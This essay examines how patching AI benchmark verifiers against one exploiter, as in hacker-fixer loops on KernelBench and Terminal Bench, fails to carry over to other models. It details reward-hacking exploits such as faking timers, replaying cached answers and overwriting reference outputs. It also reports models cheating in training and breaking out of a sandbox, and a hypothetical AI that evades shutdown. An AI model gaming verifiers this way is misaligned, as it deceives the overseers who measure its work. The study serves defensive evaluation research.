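# Overfitting a specification to one exploiter: what patching and retesting leaves for a different optimizer

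## What it means to patch a specification, and why a fix may not carry over

Developers train and grade AI systems against a *specification*, which is whatever decides when a system earns a reward or a pass. It may be a reward function, a test suite, a rubric, or the environment that enforces them. The *verifier* is the part of the specification that runs as code and awards the score. Specifications seldom match exactly what their writers intended. For example, a coding agent that has to get rid of a failing test can repair the program or delete the test, and a verifier that only counts failures gives both the same score. Deleting the test is an *exploit*, a way to earn the score without doing the intended task.

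Developers usually repair a specification in a cycle. They run an *exploiter* (a person, a model or a search procedure that looks for exploits), study what it finds, write a *patch* (a change to the specification that should block the exploit), and let the exploiter try again. They stop when it finds nothing. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this cycle for benchmarks that score AI agents. One language model attacks, a second writes the patch, and a solver then attempts the task honestly, so that a patch that also blocks real solutions can be discarded. If the attacker fails three times in a row, the task counts as "robust against the current hacker", a label that correctly limits the claim to that one attacker.

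Two rates measure how well a patch works. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that earn the score illegitimately. Researchers calculate it as either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of tasks with at least one success. The *benign solve rate* is the share of legitimate attempts that the specification accepts, and it falls when patches are too strict.

Toronto went through something like this cycle with its food waste bins. Raccoons had been opening the first model, which had only a latch, for more than a decade. The city then signed a 31-million-dollar contract for about half a million new bins with a rotating handle and a gravity lock. *Toronto built a better green bin and -- oops -- maybe a smarter raccoon* (Dempsey, 2018) reports that the animal behaviourist Suzanne MacDonald had spent a week in 2015 testing three prototypes in her yard, baited with supermarket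 chickens. Dozens of raccoons tried to open them, one for six hours, but none got in. MacDonald concluded that an animal without opposable thumbs could not turn the handle. In 2018 Dempsey's camera, in another neighbourhood, recorded a raccoon turning it. According to 99% Invisible's *Raccoon Resistance*, raccoons did this by first knocking the bin over, which makes the handle much easier to turn. A representative of the manufacturer tightened the handles on the street, but that did not solve the problem.

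MacDonald's raccoons roughly correspond to an *in-loop exploiter*, whose discoveries are the basis for the patches. Dempsey's raccoon was a *held-out exploiter*, which played no part in the design and only tested the result. The manufacturer blamed a screw that works loose with use, so the bin may have changed as well as the raccoon. The new lock was not a failure, though. NPR's *There's No Stopping Toronto's 'Uber-Raccoon'* (2018) gives the city's figure of 24 raccoon complaints among nearly half a million bins. The week in the yard was decent evidence about raccoons like those in the yard, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about raccoons in general. MacDonald also doubts that the trick will spread, since raccoons do not teach it to each other. AI systems are more exposed than Toronto in this respect, because training reinforces whatever scored, so one lucky find can become a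 policy's regular behaviour.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a general reason to expect patches to fail in this way. Suppose a system ranks its options by some criterion and X comes out on top. The programmers dislike X, so they add a penalty that they think covers everything of that kind. The rest of the criterion still favours the features that made X rank highest, so the new winner is liable to be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty, and X′ may be just as bad.

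Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of brain states. At first it does harmless things, such as telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. Then its programmers make it more capable, and each gain in capability gives it new options.

| What now scores best | What the programmers add |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | A penalty of 100 points for the AI administering heroin |
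| Giving people cocaine | Penalties for each drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| Inventing a happiness drug that is on no list | A penalty for the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Building a separate machine that administers heroin | An extension of the penalty to machines in general |
| Paying humans to administer heroin | A penalty on involuntary happiness drugs whoever gives them, with room left for psychiatric hospitals |
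| Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily | A penalty of 100 points for AIs persuading humans to use drugs |

After the last patch, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. It keeps growing more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it becomes able to alter human brains so that they produce extreme quantities of their own opiates. This requires no drugs or persuasion, so none of the penalties applies.

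The system in round *i* maximises a utility function *Uᵢ* and finds an optimum *Xᵢ* that people reject, so they subtract a penalty *Pᵢ* to get *Uᵢ₊₁* = *Uᵢ* − *Pᵢ*. The new function has an acceptable optimum among the options available at the time, and the repair passes its retest. When the set of options later grows, the maximum of the same *Uᵢ₊₁* moves to *Xᵢ₊₁*, which differs from *Xᵢ* by about as much as it takes to escape *Pᵢ*. The behaviour turns bad because the set of reachable options has changed, even though the function has not. A gain in intelligence can change that set, and so can giving the same specification to a different optimizer.

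Yudkowsky attached three conditions to the argument. First, the system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, so that blocking X sends the search on to X′. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X, as in pharmacology. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, one can ban the centre square and check by hand that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programs avoid the problem because the rules define a win exactly, so the definition needs no patches. Most verifiers for open-ended work do not avoid it, because their writers cannot define exactly what they want and rely on patches instead.

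An early case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used around 1981 to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each side to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleets used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged front-line ships. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make the swap take longer. By Lenat's account, the change created more loopholes than it closed. One was to have damaged ships sink themselves so they would not slow the fleet. Both tricks removed damaged ships from the line, but the new rule addressed only the swap.

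Alignment researchers call a problem *patch-resistant* when they expect simple fixes to fail and the same trouble to reappear elsewhere, though the problem may still have a solution. The happiness example resists patches because human values are too complicated for a short list of penalties to specify. Other problems resist patches because many different plans include the same useful step. For example, an AI that achieves more of its goal while it runs can serve that goal by deleting the code behind its shutdown button. If the programmers penalise deletion, the AI can add a routine that restarts it after shutdown. If they penalise restarting, a second system can carry on the work while the first is technically off.

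Yudkowsky wanted AI systems to operate within a whitelist of conservative, approved categories of strategies, instead of choosing among all conceivable policies minus a blacklist. A verifier built this way accepts only solutions of a known form, so it rejects unforeseen exploits by default, but it also rejects unforeseen honest solutions, which lowers the benign solve rate. How much that matters depends on the task. Whitelisting the answer to an arithmetic problem loses nothing, but a faster program for a graphics chip is valuable partly because nobody has written it before.

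In the comments under the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted the mechanism but doubted that it would matter much. He thought a system that maximises something and rules out some bad solutions with an improvised penalty was so plainly doomed that reasonable people would not build it, and he took the problem as an argument against explicit goals altogether. Yudkowsky replied that the more sophisticated designs Christiano had in mind would probably also end up maximising over a rich space. Christiano was discussing the goals of advanced systems, where the question remains open, but people already patch verifiers in this way. Zhong and colleagues describe the standard response as finding an exploit, patching that verifier and moving on.

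### Learning what a patch is for

A person who hears that the white vase was valuable won't then smash the blue one. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) asked whether a machine could make the same inference. He suggested replacing the instruction "avoid X" with the information "people are telling you to avoid X", and letting the system work out what else those people would want it to avoid. Image classifiers already do something similar. They treat the dog photographs in their training set as examples of a wider class, though they could in principle learn "dog" as anything nearly identical to those photographs and call everything else a cat.

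Armstrong worked through an example in which a robot on a grid loses one point for every turn before it reaches a flag. With no other rule, it drives over whatever is in the way, including babies. With a penalty of 100 points for hitting a baby, it avoids the baby but drives over vases. In a third version, the robot treats the baby as one example of a thing not to crush, and learns from other labelled examples that people value about one object in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby. Each unknown object then carries an expected loss of 10/6, or about 1.7 points, so the robot makes detours around objects that no patch covers. Its best route takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.3.

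A harder problem is that people misjudge how much they have left out. In Armstrong's second example, they would say with hindsight that one object in three was valuable, but they first estimate one in twelve, correct it to one in nine after some breakages, and settle on one in six. A robot with the history of these corrections can infer that each fell short and go straight to one in three.

For this to work, the system has to treat a patch as a comment from a fallible person, not just as a number subtracted from its score. It also needs a record of past corrections and a model of human preferences broad enough to include things nobody has thought to mention. In the comments, Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, questioned the last requirement. He asked how the system would deduce that people were wrong if they assigned a harmful activity a value of zero and expressed no doubt about it. Armstrong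 answered that this part of the proposal was "more aspirational" and not yet worked out. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not meet even the first requirement, because a patched verifier is the old program with another condition added, and the policy in training receives a score without the reason for it.

Some recent evidence nevertheless favours Armstrong's idea, at least for teaching a model directly. Anthropic tests its Claude models with honeypots, scenarios that offer an opportunity to misbehave. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that training a model on good responses to honeypots much like those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on the same responses, rewritten to include the model's deliberation about values and ethics, reduced it to 3%. Examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice worked as well with about 1/28 of the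 data, although they resembled the test far less. Anthropic was measuring its own models, and it changed the model, not the test. The results suggest that teaching reasons generalises better than teaching examples, but a verifier has no place for reasons.

### Four holes and two exploiters

How well a patch protects against a second exploiter depends on where each exploiter searches. Suppose a specification has four holes, tester A is the in-loop exploiter, and optimizer B is the held-out one. Each attempt uses at most one hole. Each entry is the probability that a single attempt succeeds through a given hole.

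| | Tester A | Optimizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hole 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Hole 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hole 3 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Hole 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Attack success rate before patching | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Attack success rate with holes 1 and 2 closed | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The developers see what A found, so they close holes 1 and 2. A's success rate drops by almost 98% and B's by 20%. Both patches work perfectly, but those two holes accounted for only 0.10 of B's original success rate of 0.50.

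Retesting with A will probably not reveal the difference. If the developers stop after three failed attempts, A misses hole 3 with probability 0.99³, or 97%. The chance that A misses it is still about 60% after 50 attempts, and falls below 5% only after 299. A will never find hole 4, however long it searches. Given ten attempts at the same specification, B succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%.

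The figure of 0.40 also assumes that B still directs a tenth of its attempts at holes 1 and 2, which are now closed. An optimizer that detects the block will try something else. If B draws again from its usual repertoire whenever it meets a closed hole, its success rate becomes 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. (The same rule raises A's rate only from 0.01 to 0.017.) If B sends all the blocked attempts to holes 3 and 4, its success rate returns to 0.50, where it was before the patches.

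Training can raise the rate above its starting point, because B then also shifts effort away from its failures. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of a successful exploit. The rate then rises from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84. Without the two patches, it would have risen from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89. The patches have therefore delayed B by about 0.6 of a round.

Real patches are less tidy than these. A patch may close neighbouring holes that nobody has found, or it may open new ones, as the wargame's organisers discovered. The two columns may also be much more alike. Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation, with similar training data and capabilities, tend to find similar attacks, in which case patching against one does protect against the other. This is reasonable but uncertain, because one set of patches in their own experiments greatly reduced a Gemini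 model's success and left a Claude model's unchanged.

Holes that survive patching matter most when the specification is used for training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes environments that allow cheating, or cannot be solved without it, as "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". During a month-long freeze that spring, Anthropic had flagged over 10% of its production environments for faults of various kinds. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 hackable environments, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic did not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of misalignment, and when it later looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in one of that summer's security incidents, it found no single root cause.

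### How far the comparison with overfitting goes

A similar failure in statistics is called overfitting. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit chance features of its training sample, so that its error is low on that sample and high on new cases. In the example above, A's exploits are the training sample, the patches are the fitted parameters, and A's remaining success rate of 0.01 is the training error. Statisticians check for overfitting by measuring error on data they left out of the fitting, and testing the patched specification against B is the equivalent check here.

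Held-out test data stay the same after a classifier is trained, and the usual guarantees assume that they came from the same source as the training set. An exploiter, however, chooses its attack, and may choose it after seeing what the patches block. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that an image classifier that withstands a quick method of computing misleading inputs may still fail against a slower, more thorough search. They add that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause a failure, while security requires some assurance of an upper bound.

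This limits how much the statistician's remedies can help. More data from the right source will usually reduce overfitting, but more attempts by A will never turn up hole 4. A thousand attempts by B would let the developers estimate its current success rate to within about three percentage points, but would not show what a third exploiter might do. Once the developers patch holes 3 and 4, which B found, B has become an in-loop exploiter, and its next clean retest is no stronger evidence than A's was.

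The result also depends on how developers use B. In the example, they can replay B's old attacks against the patched specification, which gives B no chance to adapt and yields 0.40. They can also run an *adaptive attack*, one designed or trained afresh against the patched system, which yields anything from 0.44 to 0.84, depending on how B redirects its search and how long it trains.

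## KernelBench: patches built from one model's attacks, tested on another's

Zhong and colleagues applied their loop to KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write *GPU kernels*, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics chips. They then attacked the patched verifier with two models that had not been used in the patching, one from the same family as the in-loop exploiter and one from a different developer.

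*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 250 tasks from machine-learning practice. In each, the model gets a working program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and must write a faster replacement. The verifier compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs, then times both. In Zhong and colleagues' setup, the reward is the speedup (the original's running time divided by the replacement's), with no upper limit.

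The verifier has to run the code it is judging, and that code can interfere with the measurement. For example, a submission can make any program look infinitely fast by replacing the clock function with one that always returns zero. GPUs can also run several queues of operations at once, and KernelBench originally timed only the main one. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, reports that 82 of the model's 250 programs moved work to an untimed queue. Their apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that automatic checks on a later benchmark of the same kind rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, most often for computing at a lower numerical precision than the task required. KernelBench's maintainers write in Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* that "Even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge".

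### The loop and the test

The loop's hacker (the in-loop exploiter), fixer and solver repeat these steps:

1. The hacker has up to three attempts per round to find an exploit, and before each retry it can read summaries of the attempts that failed. On KernelBench, a reported speedup of tenfold or more counts as a successful exploit.
2. The fixer receives the record of the attack and the verifier's source code, and edits a copy of the verifier. If it judges that the hacker really solved the task, it can say so and leave the verifier alone.
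3. The solver attempts the task against the edited verifier. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer the record of the failure for another try.
4. The hacker attacks again, until it fails three times in one round or has had ten rounds of attack.

Zhong and colleagues added two options. The hacker can make a *verifier-aware attack*, reading the current verifier's source code, or a *blind* one, seeing only the task and its working environment. The fixers can also share patches. All the simplest KernelBench tasks use one verifier, so a patch for one task can protect the others. When new shared patches arrive for a task, one round goes to merging them instead of to an attack.

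Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, served as both hacker and fixer on the 100 simplest KernelBench tasks for about 24 hours. Zhong and colleagues then tested the verifier for one task, multiplying two square matrices, against two held-out models. These were Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made 49 attacks without hints and about 50 honest attempts. There were also 133 attacks with hints, which described 15 exploits from public reports. An attack succeeded if it reported a speedup of at least 12x, and an honest attempt passed if it ran at no less than half the original's speed.

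| Verifier | Gemini, hinted attacks | Gemini, unhinted attacks | Gemini, honest | Opus, hinted attacks | Opus, unhinted attacks | Opus, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 62% | 76% | 98% | 44% | 61% | 90% |
| Blind hacker, no sharing (stopped at round 2) | 52% | 20% | 98% | 44% | 61% | 90% |
| Blind hacker, shared patches (round 5) | 6% | 0% | 98% | 2% | 6% | 90% |
| Verifier-aware hacker, no sharing (round 8) | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
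| Full loop, relaxed: round 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% | 11% | 2% | 90% |
| Full loop, relaxed: round 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% | 15% | 2% | 92% |
| Full loop, relaxed: rounds 8, 11 and 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Full loop, raw: round 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Full loop, raw: round 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full loop, raw: round 11 | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Full loop, raw: round 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

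(The "full loop" used both verifier access and shared patches. "Relaxed" means that Zhong and colleagues afterwards removed two restrictions that had blocked honest solutions.)

### Robust after two rounds

The blind loop without shared patches is the clearest case of overfitting to one exploiter. Flash ran out of attacks in round 2, and the task was labeled "robust". Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted success fell from 76% to 20%, or from about 37 of its 49 attacks to 10. Opus 4.7 still succeeded with about 30 of its 49, the same as against the original verifier, and its hinted attacks did no worse than before. A developer who retested only with the stronger Gemini model would have reported that the patches removed nearly three quarters of successful attacks.

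These figures come from a single run on one task. If Flash had found a different exploit in the first round, the patches might have blocked Opus's attacks but not Gemini's. The gap between the two models is too large to be sampling error from the 49 attacks, but one run is not enough to estimate how often a short loop would produce such a gap.

The full loop held both models' rates at 0% from round 8 onwards. Either addition alone was nearly as effective. Opus's unhinted rate fell to 6% with shared patches and a blind hacker, and to 0% with verifier access and no sharing.

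Verifier access let Flash target particular checks instead of guessing what they were. On one task, a pooling operation, Flash read that the score was the original program's time divided by the submission's. To raise the score, it found the original program in memory and slowed it down by giving it useless work to do before each timed run. The verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. A blind attacker could have found this attack by considering how speedups are measured, but none did in 49 attempts on that task, while Flash with access to the source found it twice.

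With sharing, by contrast, none of the defences in the final matrix-multiplication verifier came from its own fixer. Fixers on 45 tasks contributed 171 changes to the common pool over the whole run, and this verifier contained code from 13 other tasks. Its defences included running the original and the submission in separate processes, hiding the program's internal state from the submission, and choosing random inputs that the submission could not predict.

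The hacker in the shared but blind configuration was still Gemini 3 Flash, and it had no more information about the verifier than before. Yet the resulting patches stopped nearly everything Opus tried. So at least some of the holes Opus had been using were ones that Flash could find, or ones that a patch for another Flash exploit would cover. Two rounds on one task had sampled too little of what Flash could do. Sharing probably also improved the patches, because Zhong and colleagues told the fixers to contribute only general repairs, which are more likely to close holes that nobody has found yet.

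The loop's stopping signal was a poor guide to how well the verifier resisted other models. In the blind configuration, the loop stopped after Flash failed three times, but Opus could still cheat in most of its attempts, so a blind hacker's early failure is not evidence of a strong verifier. In the full configuration, Flash was still finding new exploits when the run ended, although neither held-out model had succeeded since round 8. Flash had the source code in that configuration and could search a larger set of attacks than a blind hacker, so its continued success did not show that the verifier was weak against blind attackers.

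### Honest solutions in one style

Patches can also overfit to the honest solutions used to check them. To save effort on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the original PyTorch program as the solver. That program never calls the PyTorch function that compiles custom GPU code, although the task instructions show that function as the normal way to submit a kernel. One of Flash's patches disabled some tools for inspecting a running program that attackers could use to reach the verifier's data. The compiling function needs the same tools, so the patched verifier rejected honest custom kernels but still accepted the original program.

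In round 11, the fixer partly corrected this without human help. While merging shared patches, with no attack to respond to, it tested the merged patch on an honest kernel of the usual type. The kernel failed, so the fixer narrowed the patch. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's.

The remaining trouble came from a restriction meant to stop submissions from finishing their work in the background. The verifier ran each timed call in a new thread (a separate line of execution within the program). Opus often opened its own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library, which becomes invalid outside the thread that opened it. Gemini usually used the connection that PyTorch provides, so the restriction hardly affected it. Both styles are legitimate, and the unpatched verifier had accepted both at rates of 90% or more.

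The improvement lasted one round. In rounds 12 and 13 the fixer merged the shared patches again, and the broad version of the patch overwrote the repaired one. The pool still held the broad version because fixers on other tasks had not made the same check. The final raw verifier accepted no honest solutions from either model.

Its attack success rate was also 0%, but a verifier that rejects every submission would get the same result. An exploit delivered as a custom kernel would fail there for the same reason as an honest kernel, whether or not any patch detected the exploit. The raw attack figures at rounds 8 and 13 are therefore almost no evidence of whether the verifier could distinguish cheating from honest work.

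Zhong and colleagues later showed Flash the final verifier and one honest kernel that it had rejected, and asked for the smallest edit that would let the kernel pass. Flash removed both restrictions. Honest pass rates rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the attack rates at rounds 8, 11 and 13 stayed at zero, so the main result does not depend on the verifier rejecting everything. But the example kernel used the matrix library much as Opus does, so the 92% is a weaker test of new styles than it looks. A model with a third way of writing kernels might still have its honest work rejected.

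### Do models share a repertoire of exploits?

If models of one generation tend to find the same exploits, as Zhong and colleagues argue, developers mainly need to update the hacker when new models appear.

Research on ordinary mistakes gives the argument some support. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for accurate models, and found more overlap between models that share a developer or underlying architecture. Both papers studied wrong answers to questions, whereas a model attacking a verifier can try a plan, see it fail and pick another. But if exploits follow the same pattern, a Gemini hacker should be a better stand-in for another Gemini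 model than for Claude.

The blind loop without sharing fits that prediction, as its patches greatly reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success and had no effect on Opus's. Round 5 of the full loop fits it too. Removing the two restrictions at that point raised Gemini's unhinted success from 0% to 61% and its hinted success from 5% to 41%, while Opus's rates stayed at 2% and 15%. The restrictions were blocking most of Gemini's attacks and none of Opus's, so the two models must have been relying on different holes. By round 8, other patches had closed the holes Gemini was using.

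Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, a collection of exploits on terminal tasks from much of the same team, also concluded that models cheat in different styles. They removed the models' commentary from the records and had another model rate how suspicious the remaining actions looked. It rated a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one about 95% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 88% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This evidence is indirect because it shows a difference in how visible the cheating was, and the models could still have been using the same holes.

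When told to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163. Two models can know the same exploits and use them at very different rates. For a tester, the rate matters as much as the knowledge, because a hacker that often solves the task honestly will spend fewer of its three attempts looking for exploits.

So the argument is probably right about a large set of shared exploits, such as tampering with the clock, but it doesn't justify skipping a test with another model. The blind loop used models that Zhong and colleagues themselves treat as a suitable hacker and target, and switching to another developer's model was enough to undo its result.

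### Rescoring a fixed set of attacks

Zhong and colleagues collected each model's attacks once and ran the same submissions against every version of the verifier. They argued that this is equivalent to collecting new attacks for each version. A blind exploiter cannot see the verifier and never learns whether its submissions passed, so changing the verifier cannot affect what it submits.

The argument is correct for that kind of attacker. The method even has an advantage over fresh attacks, because any change in the success rate, apart from timing noise, must come from the verifier and not from differences between batches of submissions. This also makes the unchanged 61% for Opus more informative, since the patches were tested against some thirty specific kernels known to work and the number that succeeded stayed the same.

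A model in reinforcement learning can learn from the reward which attempts passed, even if it never sees the source code. *Kevin* (2025), another paper on training models to write kernels, explains how this can quickly encourage cheating. Training of this kind compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem. When the model cannot yet write a correct kernel, a kernel that cheats may be the only one with any reward, so training reinforces it strongly. An early, small model learned to call the original program instead of replacing it. A larger one rewrote only the operations that needed little compute and left the heavier ones to PyTorch, so the developers gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators.

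Training also involves many more attempts than a test. If 49 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. An exploit with a 1% chance per attempt, which 49 attacks would probably miss, would turn up around 100 times in 10,000 training attempts. *CUDA-L1* says that developers cannot anticipate such hacks before training and discover them only while it runs. That is too pessimistic about the most common hacks, which appear on public lists, but an untrained model's old submissions are clearly a poor sample of what a trained one will do.

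Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of the company's models improved by 20% on a coding benchmark over a weekend of training because it had learned to look up reference solutions in the project's version history. Poolside removed the history, but its staff reviewed more samples and found that the cheating continued.

Zhong and colleagues recommend using their loop during reinforcement learning, with a hacker of the same class as the model in training. If developers kept updating that hacker from the model itself, it would learn from the reward too, and the loop would at least be patching against the right attacker. The KernelBench experiment did not test this, because its held-out models were fixed, made their attacks once and received no feedback.

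### Five repairs to one task

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the loop and tested it with stronger attacks. The new version first moves the verifier into its own container, where the submission can't reach it. An external profiler measures GPU time so that the submitted code can't tamper with the timing. The hacker can always read the verifier's source. A patch must satisfy a reviewer that looks for weakened checks, accept every honest solution already on file, and let a new solver complete the task without hints. For KernelBench, the hacker was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, and hackers and fixers could read notes from other tasks.

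Task 048 is to write a fast program that averages a very large block of numbers along one dimension. The verifier saved the original program's answers in a file and compared the submission's answers with them. Terra first overwrote the saved answers with zeros and returned zeros, which passed the comparison. The fixer then let only the solution file pass from the submission's container to the verifier's. Next, Terra read the saved answers and returned them. The fixer made the submission run before the original program, so that there were no answers to copy. In the third attack, the submission altered the original program, which it still had permission to write to. The fixer gave the submission a restricted user account and its own working directory, and moved the original program's source code to a protected place.

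These attacks had all corrupted or copied the standard of comparison. Once that was no longer possible, Terra exploited the difference between how the verifier checked a kernel and how it timed one. The verifier checked a few calls for correct answers, then timed others without checking their output. Terra's kernel gave correct answers during the checks and returned zeros, which took little computation, during timing. The fixer made the verifier check the output of every timed call. But all these calls used the same input, so Terra computed the average once, stored it, and returned the stored copy each time. The verifier also checked that the kernel was launching GPU work, but a few tiny operations were enough to pass.

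The fifth patch supplied a new input for every call, in the same order for the original and the submission. Since each input takes up about 8 GiB of memory, the verifier had to create and delete inputs one at a time. All five patches accepted every honest solution on file and a new one. In the next round, Terra's three attacks scored below the reward threshold, and the loop stopped with the label "robust".

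Claude Opus 5, which had not taken part, then found another exploit. It moved the averaging to the CPU and sent only trivial operations to the GPU. The profiler counted only GPU time, so the kernel looked extremely fast. A timer that measured total elapsed time would have included the CPU work. The profiler, which Zeng and colleagues had introduced to close a different hole, therefore probably created this one.

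Each of Terra's later attacks was close to the one before, as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts. After the verifier began checking the timed answers, for example, the easiest way to keep cheating was to make those answers correct without recomputing them. *SOL-ExecBench* had already recorded 67 submissions that did this by storing correct results during the check and replaying them during timing. A fixer with that list could have skipped at least one round.

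Some checks do not depend on a list of exploits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends calculating the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work, and distrusting any faster result. In task 048 the kernel has to read about 8 GiB of data. The group's example chip, an NVIDIA H100, reads at most 3.35 terabytes per second, so it would need at least 2.6 milliseconds. A kernel that returns zeros, replays a stored answer or does the averaging elsewhere would probably show a GPU time well below that limit, whichever model produced it. The limit would not catch the attack on the pooling task, where the hacker slowed the original down, because the submission's own time could still be above it.

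### Attackers who can read the verifier

Zeng and colleagues tested 53 KernelBench tasks with three held-out models, which made three attempts per task under each condition. Each cell below lists the rates for the original verifier, the separated verifier before any patches, and the final patched verifier, in that order.

| Model | Blind attacks | Blind attacks with hints | Verifier-aware attacks | Honest attempts |
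|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5% → 0% → 0% | 88.7% → 0% → 0% | 95.6% → 96.9% → 62.9% | 95.6% → 98.7% → 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 3.1% → 0% | 67.9% → 3.8% → 0% | 98.1% → 92.5% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 100% → 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% → 1.3% → 1.9% | 27.7% → 0.6% → 0.6% | 64.2% → 74.2% → 44.0% | 92.5% → 92.5% → 90.6% |

Blind attacks almost disappeared before the hacker had found anything. Moving the verifier and the timer out of reach cut Sol's rate from 85.5% to zero, so the patches had little left to improve. Honest pass rates also held up for all three models, even though Zeng and colleagues now required honest kernels to reach 95% of the original's speed. Their three tests for patches seem to have prevented the damage to one model's style seen in the earlier experiment.

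The hinted figures are weaker evidence than the earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues describe their hints in general as publicly documented exploits, but their appendix shows that the seven KernelBench hints summarise exploits from their own preliminary hardening runs. The developers therefore already knew the attacks described in the hints given to the held-out models, and may have built some of the defences with those attacks in mind. The 15 hints in the earlier experiment came from other teams' reports.

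With access to the source code, the same models still succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts. With only three tries per task, Sol found at least one working exploit on 90.6% of the tasks, Opus on 88.7% and Gemini on 75.5%. The patches made cheating less reliable but did not prevent it on most tasks.

How much this matters depends on who can see the verifier. Training environments can keep it hidden, so the blind figures are the relevant ones there, though the problem of reward feedback still applies. Public competitions often can't hide it. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a defense of live kernel contests whose evaluation code was public. It used fixed rules, hardware limits and a language-model judge whose findings became new rules. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37%, which still meant 152 of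 them. Most participants had not been told to cheat, so these percentages can't be compared with those from a test in which every attempt is an attack.

The verifier-aware results also complicate the idea that patches protect mainly against the hacker's own family. Between separation and the final patches, the success rate of Sol, which like Terra belongs to the GPT-5.6 family, fell by 34 percentage points. Gemini's fell by 30, a larger drop relative to its starting rate, and Opus's fell by only 11. In both papers a Claude model gained the most from whatever the hacker had missed, though the versions, hackers and conditions all differed. The in-loop results did not reveal this in advance, since Terra's three failures on task 048 looked the same whether the next model to try was Gemini or Opus. Repeated patching against verifier-aware hackers gave similar partial gains on terminal tasks, where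 there is more evidence on how the gains accumulate over rounds.

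## Terminal Bench: repeated repair against attackers that can read the checks

In Terminal Bench, an AI agent uses a command line to do a task, such as fixing a program or configuring a server, inside a *container*, an isolated copy of a small computer system. Test scripts then inspect the result and score it. Unlike the simplest KernelBench tasks, which share a verifier, these tasks share only some test code, and most of the checks that determine whether the agent passes are specific to each task.

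### Two counts from the same attacks

Zhong et al. and Zeng et al. both describe an audit of how many such tasks an agent can cheat on. Without seeing the verifiers, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) attacked tasks from Terminal Bench, Terminal Bench 2.0, two related sets, and SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks. The attackers passed the verifiers 4,848 times, and a language model judge classed 3,632 of those passes as cheating. Both papers give these figures but differ on how many tasks were exploitable. Zhong et al. reported 323 out of 1,968 (16%) in June 2026, and Zeng et al. reported 409 out of 1,860 (22%) in October.

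Both papers count 238 exploitable SETA tasks, so the whole difference comes from the Terminal Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, it rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The collections overlap, and both papers remove duplicates from the family's count, so a different way of removing them may account for some of the change. Neither paper explains the change, so the share of exploitable tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, could be 15% or 53%. Even the higher figure reflects only the exploits that three blind models found.

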